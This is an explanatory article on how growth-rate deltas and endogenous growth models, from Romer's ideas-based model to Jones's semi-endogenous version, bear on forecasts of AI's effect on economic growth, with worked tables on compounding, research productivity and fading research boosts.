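# Growth-Rate Deltas and Endogenous Growth Models of Transformative AI

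## Growth rates, baselines and the differences between them

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In rich countries it has been a few percent a year for generations, and economists disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change that. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts, twelve of them below 3 points. The lowest, 0.07 points, comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest, 30 points, comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI.

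Part of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Acemoglu's figure is for productivity in the United States. Epoch AI's is for the total growth of world output, including the 3 percent or so that the world has been growing anyway, so the increase it implies is closer to 27 points. That correction hardly narrows the range. Different methods don't explain all of it either. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with other inputs and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much. The rest of the disagreement is about how AI affects an economy. Much of the argument draws on endogenous growth theory, which treats new technology as the product of research inside the economy.

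### Three growth-rate deltas

A growth-rate delta is the difference between two growth rates, in percentage points a year. Which two makes all the difference, and debates about AI involve at least three pairs:

- The AI-baseline delta is output growth with AI minus output growth on the path the same economy would follow without it.
- The progress-output gap is the difference between how fast AI systems improve or get cheaper and how fast total output grows.
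- The leader-follower delta is the growth rate of the country, bloc or firm that is ahead minus the growth rate of one behind it.

These measures can have very different values. Suppose a country's output would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, but the amount of AI work that a dollar buys doubles every year, which raises the country's growth to 2.3 percent. A second country develops no AI of its own but rents the same systems over the internet, and its growth also rises from 2 to 2.3 percent. The AI-baseline delta is then 0.3 percentage points in both countries, the progress-output gap is 97.7 points, and the leader-follower delta is zero. If the second country loses access and its growth falls back to 2 percent, the leader-follower delta rises to 0.3 points, even though nothing has changed in the first country.

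The numbers are invented, but the combination is plausible. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that American firms and consumers are adopting AI rapidly but that its effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years.

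The gap between the rate of AI progress and the growth rate of output depends heavily on how progress is measured, since the price of a task and a score on a test can improve at very different rates. Whether the gap is 98 points or 300 therefore matters less than why such fast progress adds so little to output growth.

### Growth rates and compounding

An economy that grows at an annual rate g is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which for small rates is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

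| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Raising growth from 2 to 3 percent a year makes output about 34 percent higher after 30 years than it would have been at 2 percent. Even an extra half point matters to a government. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a case in which AI adds half a point a year to productivity growth in most of the US economy. After three decades, output is about 16 percent higher than projected, and federal debt is lower by 39 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value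 of everything a country produces in a year).

High growth rates, by contrast, are easy to underestimate. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They add that growth will not jump overnight, so it would have to be faster still in the later years. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, for example, doubling output by year 15 takes about 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten.

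Comparing forecasts also requires checking whether each is a yearly rate or a cumulative total. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe the two poles of the debate as a gain of less than 2 percent over ten years and "explosive growth" of world output above 30 percent per year. The 2 percent figure is a ten-year total, equivalent to less than 0.2 percentage points a year, whereas growth of 30 percent a year would multiply output almost fourteenfold over the same period.

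### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect moves output to a higher path that eventually grows at the same rate as the old one. A growth effect changes the growth rate permanently. In the table below, output starts at 100 and the baseline grows by 2 percent a year. The level effect is a one-time gain of 10 percent spread evenly over the first ten years, and the growth effect raises growth by one percentage point, to 3 percent a year.

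| Year | Baseline | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 243 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |

The two cases are practically the same for the first ten years, with an AI-baseline delta of about one percentage point in each. After that, the delta falls to zero in one case and stays at one point in the other. It would therefore be impossible to tell from a decade of good growth figures alone which case an economy was in.

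Earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity and computers, are usually classed as having level effects, meaning that they made countries permanently richer but growth then returned to its old rate. AI could raise both the level of output and its growth rate. Cunningham summarises a 2023 calculation by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy by value, so the level effect is an 18 percent rise in output. They then add one percentage point to annual growth, arguing that more productive researchers also innovate faster. Together, the two effects nearly double output in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third in the baseline.

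Whether faster research yields a lasting growth effect is disputed. In the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate, so it is another level effect.

A stronger possibility than either is that the growth rate keeps rising. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning faster than the exponential growth that a constant rate produces. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the example of robots that build robots and get better at it, so that their number doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

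Hyperbolic growth is a special case of this. Here the growth rate rises with the size of the economy itself, in such a way that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output Y:

dY/dt = cY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t).

If growth starts at 2 percent, then cY₀ = 0.02 and the singularity comes after 50 years. The next table compares this with the other two kinds of growth. All three start from an output of 100 and a continuously compounded growth rate of 2 percent. The current growth rate is in brackets.

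| Year | Exponential | Superexponential (rate rises 0.1 point a year) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 (2%) | 128 (3%) | 125 (2.5%) |
| 20 | 149 (2%) | 182 (4%) | 167 (3.3%) |
| 30 | 182 (2%) | 286 (5%) | 250 (5%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 495 (6%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 885 (6.9%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 949 (7%) | infinite |

The hyperbolic path trails the superexponential one for 39 years, then far exceeds it within a few more. No real economy can reach infinity, so a singularity marks the point by which something the equation omits, such as land or energy, must have begun to limit growth. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. AI Frontiers, for example, applies "economic singularity" to growth of 2 percent in year one, 8 percent in year five and 25 percent in year ten, which is superexponential but need not be hyperbolic.

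### Capital, labour and productivity

To explain growth rates, economists start with a production function, an equation that gives output from inputs. The standard one is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. Better technology changes F, so the same inputs yield more output.

The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues use the conventional US figure of 60 percent for labour, which leaves 40 percent for capital. In competitive markets, the shares also measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.4 percent.

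Total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains. Its growth is the output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not account for:

output growth = TFP growth + 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth.

In the no-AI economy of Korinek and colleagues, output grows by 2 percent a year. TFP grows by 1 percent, the labour force by a third of a percent, and capital by 2 percent. TFP contributes 1.0 percentage points of the growth in output, capital 0.8 and labour 0.2.

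Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, differs from total factor productivity (TFP). The research organisation RAND splits labour productivity growth into improvements in labour quality, capital deepening (more capital per hour worked) and TFP growth. A firm that buys more servers can therefore raise labour productivity without raising TFP.

Forecasts of TFP, labour productivity and GDP are not interchangeable. Dynan and colleagues examine a half-point increase in TFP growth that covers only the nonfarm business sector. Because that sector is about 75 percent of the economy, the increase directly adds 0.38 points to GDP growth. Firms also respond by investing more, and over 30 years the total effect is about half a point a year.

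The elasticity of substitution is also important in models of AI. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For the tasks that make up an economy, it is written as σ, and when σ is below one, every task is essential. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. If output depends on two equally important tasks, an unlimited supply of one can then at most double total output.

The same idea applies to capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between them at no more than one, so capital alone cannot sustain growth. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to sustain growth by itself.

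### The baseline that nobody observes

One of the two growth rates in the AI-baseline delta, growth without AI, is a counterfactual that cannot be measured because AI is already in use. Korinek and colleagues define their results as the gap between an economy with AI and one without, so they have to assume a growth rate for the second. They assume that US output would grow at 2 percent a year.

A figure like that has some historical support. Trammell and Korinek note that technology has raised labour productivity in the developed world by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. But that is close to a per-worker rate, whereas the 2 percent used by Korinek and colleagues is for total output and includes growth in the labour force.

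The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which makes budget and economic forecasts for the US Congress, expects potential output to grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. The office already assumes that productivity will grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, so its projections are not a no-AI baseline. Dynan and colleagues put this allowance for AI at 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. Subtracting the official projection from an AI scenario therefore measures only the effect of AI beyond that allowance.

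The total growth rate does not isolate AI's contribution. In its January 2026 forecast, the Congressional Budget Office projects growth of 1.8 percent in both 2027 and 2028. AI and new investment raise that figure, while lower immigration and a fading fiscal stimulus reduce it.

A harder problem is that growth could look ordinary while AI was contributing a lot. Dynan and colleagues raise the possibility that smaller gains from other sources will offset AI's boost. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that growth in output per head has stayed roughly steady over a century and a half, even though major new technologies arrived only now and then. If growth without AI would have slid to 1.5 percent, an economy that keeps growing at 2 percent has an AI-baseline delta of half a percentage point, but its growth figures show no break. An analyst who assumed a 2 percent baseline would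 wrongly conclude that AI had contributed nothing.

Uncertainty of a few tenths of a point in the baseline can exceed the entire effect if AI is forecast to add 0.1 points to growth, but it is irrelevant if the forecast is 15 or 30 points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of five groups, from academic economists to the general public, in which the median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is 0.5 points above the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0 percent and 0.8 points above the usual long-run baseline of 1.7 percent.

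The doubt about forecasts that large concerns the mechanism behind them. Endogenous growth models can help assess how large each of the three deltas could become and how long it could last.

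## Romer's model: why ideas can sustain growth

Until the 1980s, economists mostly explained growth with a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. In that model, workers and capital produce output, and people save part of the output and turn it into more capital. Technology also improves, but at a rate the economist simply assumes. According to *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), the conventional view in the early 1980s was that nothing else in the economy could influence productivity growth.

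In Solow's model, sustained growth depends on improving technology because capital has diminishing returns. Suppose that technology and the number of workers stay fixed, and that 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.4 percent. For output to grow by 2 percent a year, capital must then grow by 5 percent a year, so investment takes a growing share of output. If the capital stock starts at three times annual output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, investment takes 30 percent of output in the first year and 60 percent after 24 years. It would take all of output after about 42 years, so growth has to slow well before then.

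Saving more therefore raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Trammell and Korinek explain that if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays below one, output cannot even rise past a ceiling set by labour and its productivity.

All lasting growth in output per worker thus comes from technology. The model doesn't explain where technology comes from, so it cannot predict what happens to growth if AI makes research cheaper. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) explained new technology as the product of research that people do for profit. Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

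### Ideas as nonrival goods

Romer starts from three premises. The first is that growth comes mainly from better instructions for combining raw materials. For example, people used iron oxide as a pigment long before they learned to coat plastic tape with it to record video. The second is that people develop many of these instructions in response to market incentives, even if some scientists have other motives. The third, which Romer calls the most fundamental, is that once someone has paid the cost of creating a set of instructions, it can be reused at no additional cost.

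Economists call a good nonrival if many people can use it at once without using it up. Jones gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and salts that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The ingredients are rival because only one child can drink each dose, but the recipe is nonrival because any number of people can use it without making it less effective.

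Human skills are rival because a person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Software is nonrival, and by this definition so is a trained AI model, because one user's copy does not deprive anyone else of theirs. The chips that run the model are still rival.

Nonrivalry matters for growth because a firm can expand production without creating a new design. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's article gives the figure in trillions of megabytes, a mistake for trillions of bytes.) To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both factories.

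Now suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive. Two factories would then make 200,000 of these drives, or 6 million megabytes of storage. Doubling every input, including the design work, triples output.

In symbols, let A stand for ideas and X for all the rival inputs. Then

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

In economists' terms, production has constant returns to the rival inputs, and increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together. The first equation does not require that anyone be able to double all the inputs. Inputs in short supply, such as land or a rare skill, still belong on the list X.

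Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. A new computer makes one worker more productive, so a country with twice as many workers needs twice as many computers. The code for the first spreadsheet, written once, made any number of workers more productive.

### Why ideas need profits

Increasing returns conflict with the standard theory of competition, in which firms take market prices as given and each product sells for the cost of making one more unit. At that price, the disk-drive firm's revenue exactly covers its wages and the cost of its factory, leaving nothing to pay for the design. If the 10,000 hours of engineering cost $500,000, the firm loses that amount, and a firm that foresees the loss will not hire the engineers.

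Whenever the rival inputs have constant returns, paying each its marginal product (what one more unit adds to output) uses up everything the economy produces. Any payment for ideas therefore has to come out of what a rival input would have earned.

Earlier theories avoided this problem by giving up one of the three premises. Solow let ideas appear without anyone being paid for them. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow treated knowledge as a side effect of investment, which leaves out firms that do research on purpose. Others treated all knowledge as a kind of skill, which made it rival. Romer keeps all three premises and drops the assumption that firms take prices as given.

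Firms can fund research into new ideas because ideas can be excludable, meaning that the owner can prevent others from using them. Nonrivalry is a property of the good itself, but excludability also depends on law and technology. For example, copyright or encryption can make a computer program excludable, even though it is nonrival. A firm with the exclusive right to a design can charge more than the cost of production, and the difference pays for the research.

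In Romer's model, inventors can only partly exclude others from using their ideas. An inventor with a patent on a widget can stop others from making it, but not from reading the patent and learning something that helps them invent a different device. The inventor profits from the widget but earns nothing from what others learn. Both the profits and the free knowledge matter for growth, because the profits pay for research and the knowledge makes later research more productive.

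### The three sectors and the growth equation

The model has two kinds of worker. The total amount of skilled labour, which Romer calls human capital and measures by education and training, is H. The amount of ordinary labour is L. Both are fixed. Of the skilled labour, an amount R does research and the rest, H − R, produces goods. The economy has three sectors:

- The research sector uses skilled labour and the existing stock of designs, A, to produce new designs.
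- The intermediate-goods sector turns designs into machines. Each firm buys a permanent patent on one design, makes that kind of machine out of saved output and rents it out at a monopoly price.
- The final-goods sector combines both kinds of labour with every available kind of machine to produce output Y, which people either consume or save as capital.

New designs arrive according to

dA/dt = δRA,

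where δ measures how productive researchers are. Everyone doing research can use the entire stock A at the same time because it is nonrival. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δR.

The next step is from ideas to output. If firms use x machines of each kind, final output is

Y = (H − R)^a L^b A x^(1−a−b),

where a and b are the shares of output that go to skilled and ordinary labour in this sector. In the long run R and x settle at constant values, so output grows at the same rate as A:

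g = δR.

Total capital is proportional to A times x, so it grows at this rate too. The economy avoids Solow's diminishing returns because it keeps adding new kinds of machines rather than more of the same ones.

The number of researchers depends on pay. Skilled workers move between research and production until both pay the same, and what a researcher earns depends on the price of a design. That price equals the monopoly profits that the design will bring in over time, discounted at the interest rate r. Research costs money now and pays off later, so a higher interest rate makes it less attractive. Romer finds that

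g = δH − Λr, where Λ = a / [(a + b)(1 − a − b)].

The interest rate in turn depends on savers. If ρ is their impatience and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption, then r = ρ + ηg. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

g = (δH − Λρ) / (1 + Λη).

Suppose a = b = 0.3, ρ = 0.02, η = 1 and δH = 0.0475. Then Λ is 1.25, the economy grows by 1 percent a year, the interest rate is 3 percent, and 21 percent of skilled labour works in research.

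The market does too little research, partly because a new design helps all future researchers, who pay nothing for it. The monopoly markup also keeps firms from using as many machines as they should, so the owner of a design captures only a fraction 1 − a − b of what it adds to output, or 40 percent in this example. With the same numbers, Romer's formula for the growth rate that would be best for consumers gives 3.75 percent. Paying people to do research would move the economy towards that rate, but subsidizing machine purchases would not, because it would raise the return to skilled labour in production just as much as in research.

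### The assumption behind permanent growth

Growth in this model never slows because the output of new designs is proportional to the existing stock. If 1,000 researchers produce one design a year when there are 100 designs, they produce 100 a year when there are 10,000. The justification is that an engineer today has about as much schooling as one a century ago but can draw on a hundred more years of solved problems.

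Whether researchers' productivity rises in exactly that proportion is another matter. A more general version of the equation, usually called the idea production function, is

dA/dt = νR^λA^φ,

where ν plays the role of δ, and Romer's version sets both λ and φ to one. Trammell and Korinek describe φ = 1 as a knife-edge case. Suppose research effort stays constant. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate of ideas halves every time the stock quadruples, and growth eventually fades away. If φ is 1.5, the growth rate doubles every time the stock quadruples, and ideas reach infinity in finite time. Only at exactly one does constant effort produce constant growth. Economists call a model with this property fully endogenous.

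With a smaller φ, skilled workers would also gradually leave research for production, because their wages in production rise in proportion to A and their productivity in research would not keep up. This shift would slow growth further.

Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the assumption by arguing that it simplifies the mathematics and that recent history showed no sign of research opportunities running out. He added that the far future, when A would be enormous, has little bearing on his question of which features of an economy speed up or slow down the growth of ideas.

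Romer's assumption that new ideas are strictly proportional to A, the existing stock of ideas, is so strong that it makes much of the rest of the theory unnecessary. Jones considers an economy in which knowledge is rival, like machines, but still accumulates according to Romer's equation. Output per person still grows forever. Nonrivalry becomes essential to lasting growth only without strict proportionality. Jones therefore regards nonrivalry as Romer's lasting contribution and the proportionality as a flaw.

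### What a tenfold increase in research would do

Suppose that ideas grow by 1 percent a year until AI multiplies research effort by ten, after which effort stays constant. Because g = δR, ideas then grow by 10 percent a year forever. Output in the model grows as fast as ideas, so the AI-baseline delta is permanently 9 percentage points. Ignoring the transition, output is 13 times as large after 30 years as it would have been without AI, and 71 times as large after 50.

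A one-time gain in research productivity thus permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in the model of Korinek and colleagues it has only a level effect. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, growth may even exceed 10 percent a year, because research pays better and attracts more people. In the numerical illustration above, the share of skilled labour in research doubles to 42 percent, and growth rises from 1 to 20 percent a year.

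These results assume that ten times the research effort produces ten times the ideas. If λ were 0.5, because researchers duplicated one another's work, the same increase in effort would permanently raise growth to only about 3.2 percent. Trammell and Korinek also discuss fully endogenous models in which research cannot go faster than some maximum rate, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. In these models, AI could bring growth closer to the maximum but not past it.

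The assumption that φ equals one matters even more here than in Romer's article. At 10 percent a year, the stock of ideas grows as much in 30 years as it would in 287 years at 1 percent. Romer could set aside what happens when A is very large, but anyone using the model to forecast the effects of AI has to consider it, because AI would make A that large within a few decades.

### Spillovers and creative destruction

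Romer's earlier model, in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), took a different approach. Firms invest in knowledge, and some of that knowledge spreads and makes every other firm more productive. Because no firm controls these spillovers, the economy can have increasing returns while each firm still takes prices as given. Growth can speed up over time, but diminishing returns within research put an upper limit on it. Romer rejected this solution in 1990 because price-taking cannot be sustained if knowledge is nonrival and firms can keep even part of it to themselves. In his 1990 model, new machines are used alongside old ones and never make them obsolete. In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt kept the monopoly profits but had each invention improve on an existing product and take over its market. Economists call such models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described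 this process as creative destruction.

The difference matters for AI because faster invention ends each inventor's monopoly sooner, which makes each invention worth less. Trammell and Korinek point out that in many Schumpeterian models this loss of value limits growth more than a shortage of researchers does, so automating research may not raise growth at all. They cite one model in which automating research lowers growth. In that model, innovation takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one, which shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other.

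### The scale effect

In Romer's 1990 model, having more skilled labour permanently raises an economy's growth rate, not just its level of output. This is called the scale effect. The table keeps the earlier illustrative numbers and changes only the total amount of skilled labour.

| Skilled labour | Share working in research | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 21% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 3.1% |
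| 4 | 39% | 7.3% |

Doubling skilled labour more than triples growth, because a larger share of it also moves into research. With half as much skilled labour, growth stops, because the benefits of research would come too slowly to be worth the sacrifice. Romer suggests this could help explain why some poor countries have hardly grown.

The size of the population has no such effect. Adding ordinary workers increases the demand for machines, and therefore the profits from designing them, but it raises the pay of skilled workers in production by just as much. Romer concedes that the two effects cancel exactly only because of the model's particular equations. Still, the general point is that a country with a huge population, such as India or China, gains from trading with economies that have a lot of skilled labour.

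The scale effect would give the biggest producer of ideas a lasting growth advantage if countries were completely isolated, but ideas cross borders. Suppose two countries share neither goods nor ideas, and one has twice as much skilled labour as the other. According to the table, the larger would grow by 3.1 percent a year and the smaller by 1 percent, a leader-follower delta of 2.1 percentage points that never closes. Over 50 years, the larger country's output would nearly triple relative to the smaller one's. If AI can do the work of skilled researchers, a country in this position could gain the same kind of advantage by building data centres. Romer uses the same equations to argue for openness, because two identical countries that each grow by 1 percent alone would both grow by 3.1 percent if they were fully integrated.

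Some historical evidence fits the scale effect. Jones reports that Michael Kremer tested its prediction in 1993, using population as a stand-in for skilled labour, and that it held up very well over thousands of years. Romer's 1986 article compares growth in output per hour in the most productive country of each period. Growth was about zero in the Netherlands from 1700 to 1785, 0.5 percent a year in Britain from 1785 to 1820, 1.4 percent in Britain from 1820 to 1890 and 2.3 percent in the United States from 1890 to 1979. The trend is weaker in more recent data, and for American output per person since 1870 alone, Romer's test could not rule out that it was due to chance.

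The 1990 article cites narrower evidence from Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that patenting in early nineteenth-century America rose sharply in counties that gained access to water transport, such as through a new canal. This supports the premise that people invent more when they can sell to a larger market. It does not establish that more invention permanently raises the growth rate. Twentieth-century experience is evidence against that claim, since the number of researchers grew enormously while growth in the leading economies stayed roughly constant.

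## Why ideas get harder to find, and what a research boost then yields

In the decades after 1950, the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States rose more than fivefold. Under Romer's equation, g = δR, this should have raised growth of 1 percent a year to more than 5 percent, but productivity grew no faster than before. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts the scale effect, and changed Romer's model to fit that record.

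American growth had been steady for much longer than that. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) puts average growth in output per head at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. Within the second period, growth slowed from 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74 percent after 1970. Yet the share of American workers doing R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993.

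### Growth when φ is below one

Jones kept Romer's account of research for profit but let φ be smaller than one. Dividing the idea production function, dA/dt = νR^λA^φ, by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = νR^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ.

More research still raises growth, but a larger stock of ideas now lowers it. If research effort grows by n a year, the numerator grows at a rate of λn and the denominator at a rate of βg. Growth holds steady only when the two rates are equal, so in the long run

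g = λn/β = λn/(1 − φ).

Idea growth slows when it is above its long-run rate, because the denominator then outgrows the numerator, and speeds up when it is below that rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, for example, research effort growing by 3.1 percent a year leads to idea growth of 1 percent a year, wherever the economy starts. If research effort stops growing, idea growth fades towards zero.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research by profit-seeking firms still produces all the growth, but neither firms nor governments can do much to change the long-run growth rate. As long as people do the research, research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 percent.

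Many of Romer's growth effects therefore become level effects. With the numbers above, if a government permanently doubled the share of workers in research, the country would end up with 25 percent more ideas than otherwise (2^(1/3.1) = 1.25), but its growth rate would return to what it was before. The leader-follower delta is no longer permanent either. If an isolated country has twice as many researchers as another, and research effort grows equally fast in both, it eventually has 25 percent more ideas, but the two economies grow at the same rate.

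Ideas can get harder to find in this sense even if each researcher produces as many as before. If φ is 0.5, each researcher produces more new ideas as the stock grows, but not enough to maintain the stock's growth rate. Each researcher's output of new ideas falls only when φ is negative. A β of 3.1 means that φ is −2.1, so each doubling of the stock cuts that output by a factor of more than four.

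Economists have suggested two main reasons why ideas might get harder to find: researchers find the easiest ones first, and new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie et al., 2026) cites evidence from the economist Benjamin Jones that as knowledge has accumulated, researchers have trained for longer, worked in larger teams and peaked later in life.

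The effect of AI depends on which reason is right. Software that has already absorbed the literature would ease the second problem but not obviously the first. Even its effect on the second is uncertain. In the model of Mi and colleagues, AI condenses existing knowledge for human researchers, which helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant. At intermediate levels, faster AI progress can make research less productive because the AI filters out information that would later have proved valuable.

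### How fast research productivity has fallen

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure the decline in research productivity directly. They define research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing R&D spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If 100 researchers once improved a product by 2 percent a year and it now takes 1,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by 90 percent.

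The growth of ideas is harder to observe, so they use a different stand-in for each field:

| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Density of transistors | about 7% |
| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Approvals by the US regulator | 3.5% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Lower mortality, relative to clinical trials | 7.2% |
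| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Lower mortality, relative to clinical trials | 5.2% |
| Individual firms | Growth in sales, employment and similar measures | 8–10% |
| Whole US economy | TFP growth | about 5% |

Doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Crop yields have roughly doubled since 1969, but the number of researchers grew almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the research. The trend is less uniform in medicine, where the fall in drug research productivity has slowed since 2007, according to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*.

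A decline within one field would not prove much about the whole economy. Research on steam engines could yield fewer advances while engineers moved on to electric motors, without slowing total growth. The figures for firms, which can switch to new products, and for the whole economy partly address this objection. Separately, an OECD review reports that broader measures of American farm technology also show a slowdown, and that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain it.

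Research productivity falls by β percent for every 1 percent that the stock of ideas grows, so the ratio of the two rates is an estimate of β. For the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.1. (It is much lower for computer chips, whose density grew so fast that research productivity fell little for each doubling.)

That figure assumes λ = 1, which means no duplication of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses a version with λ = 3/4, which lowers β to 2.4. With research effort growing by 4 percent a year, long-run TFP growth in this version is 1.25 percent.

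### A tenfold boost that fades

In Romer's model, a tenfold increase in research effort raised growth from 1 to 10 percent a year forever. Suppose instead that λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and that research effort is already growing by 3.1 percent a year, so ideas grow by 1 percent a year. AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, after which effort keeps growing by 3.1 percent a year.

Growth again jumps to 10 percent. But while ideas grow at that rate, research productivity falls at a rate of 31 percent a year, ten times as fast as research effort grows. In symbols,

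dg/dt = g(λn − βg) = 3.1g(0.01 − g),

and with a starting value of 10 percent the solution is

g(t) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9e^(−0.031t)).

If output grows as fast as ideas, the difference between this and 1 percent is the AI-baseline delta:

| Years after the boost | Growth of ideas | AI-baseline delta | Stock of ideas relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 9.0 points | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.8 points | 1.08 |
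| 5 | 4.4% | 3.4 points | 1.31 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.9 points | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.9 points | 1.70 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 0.6 points | 1.82 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1.0% | under 0.1 points | 2.07 |

Growth falls below 5 percent in less than four years. The delta averages about 4 points in the first decade, 1.3 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The stock of ideas levels off at 2.1 times its old path, so output stays higher even after the gain in growth fades. After 30 years, output is 1.8 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 13 times in Romer's model. Korinek and colleagues build their scenarios for 2030 on the same kind of equation.

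Multiplying research effort by M eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by M^(λ/β). With λ/β at about a third, a tenfold boost roughly doubles the stock, and a hundredfold boost multiplies it by about 4.4.

The speed of the gain also depends on λ. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data determine the ratio λ/β but not whether both numbers are high or low. If both are a tenth of the values above, so that λ is 0.1 and β is 0.31, the tenfold boost still eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2.1. But adding researchers then helps so little at any one time that growth rises only from 1 to 1.26 percent, and after 30 years the stock is just 8 percent above its old path instead of 82 percent. Two economies with the same record of research and growth could therefore respond to AI very differently over the period that most forecasts cover.

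The effect of a research boost depends on β even when λ is known. In every case in the next table, λ is one and research effort grows just fast enough to give 1 percent idea growth before the tenfold boost.

| β | Growth of ideas after 10 years | After 30 years | Stock relative to old path after 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 4.4% | 5.1 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 5.4% | 3.0% | 3.3 times | 10 times |
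| 1.67 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 3.1 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |

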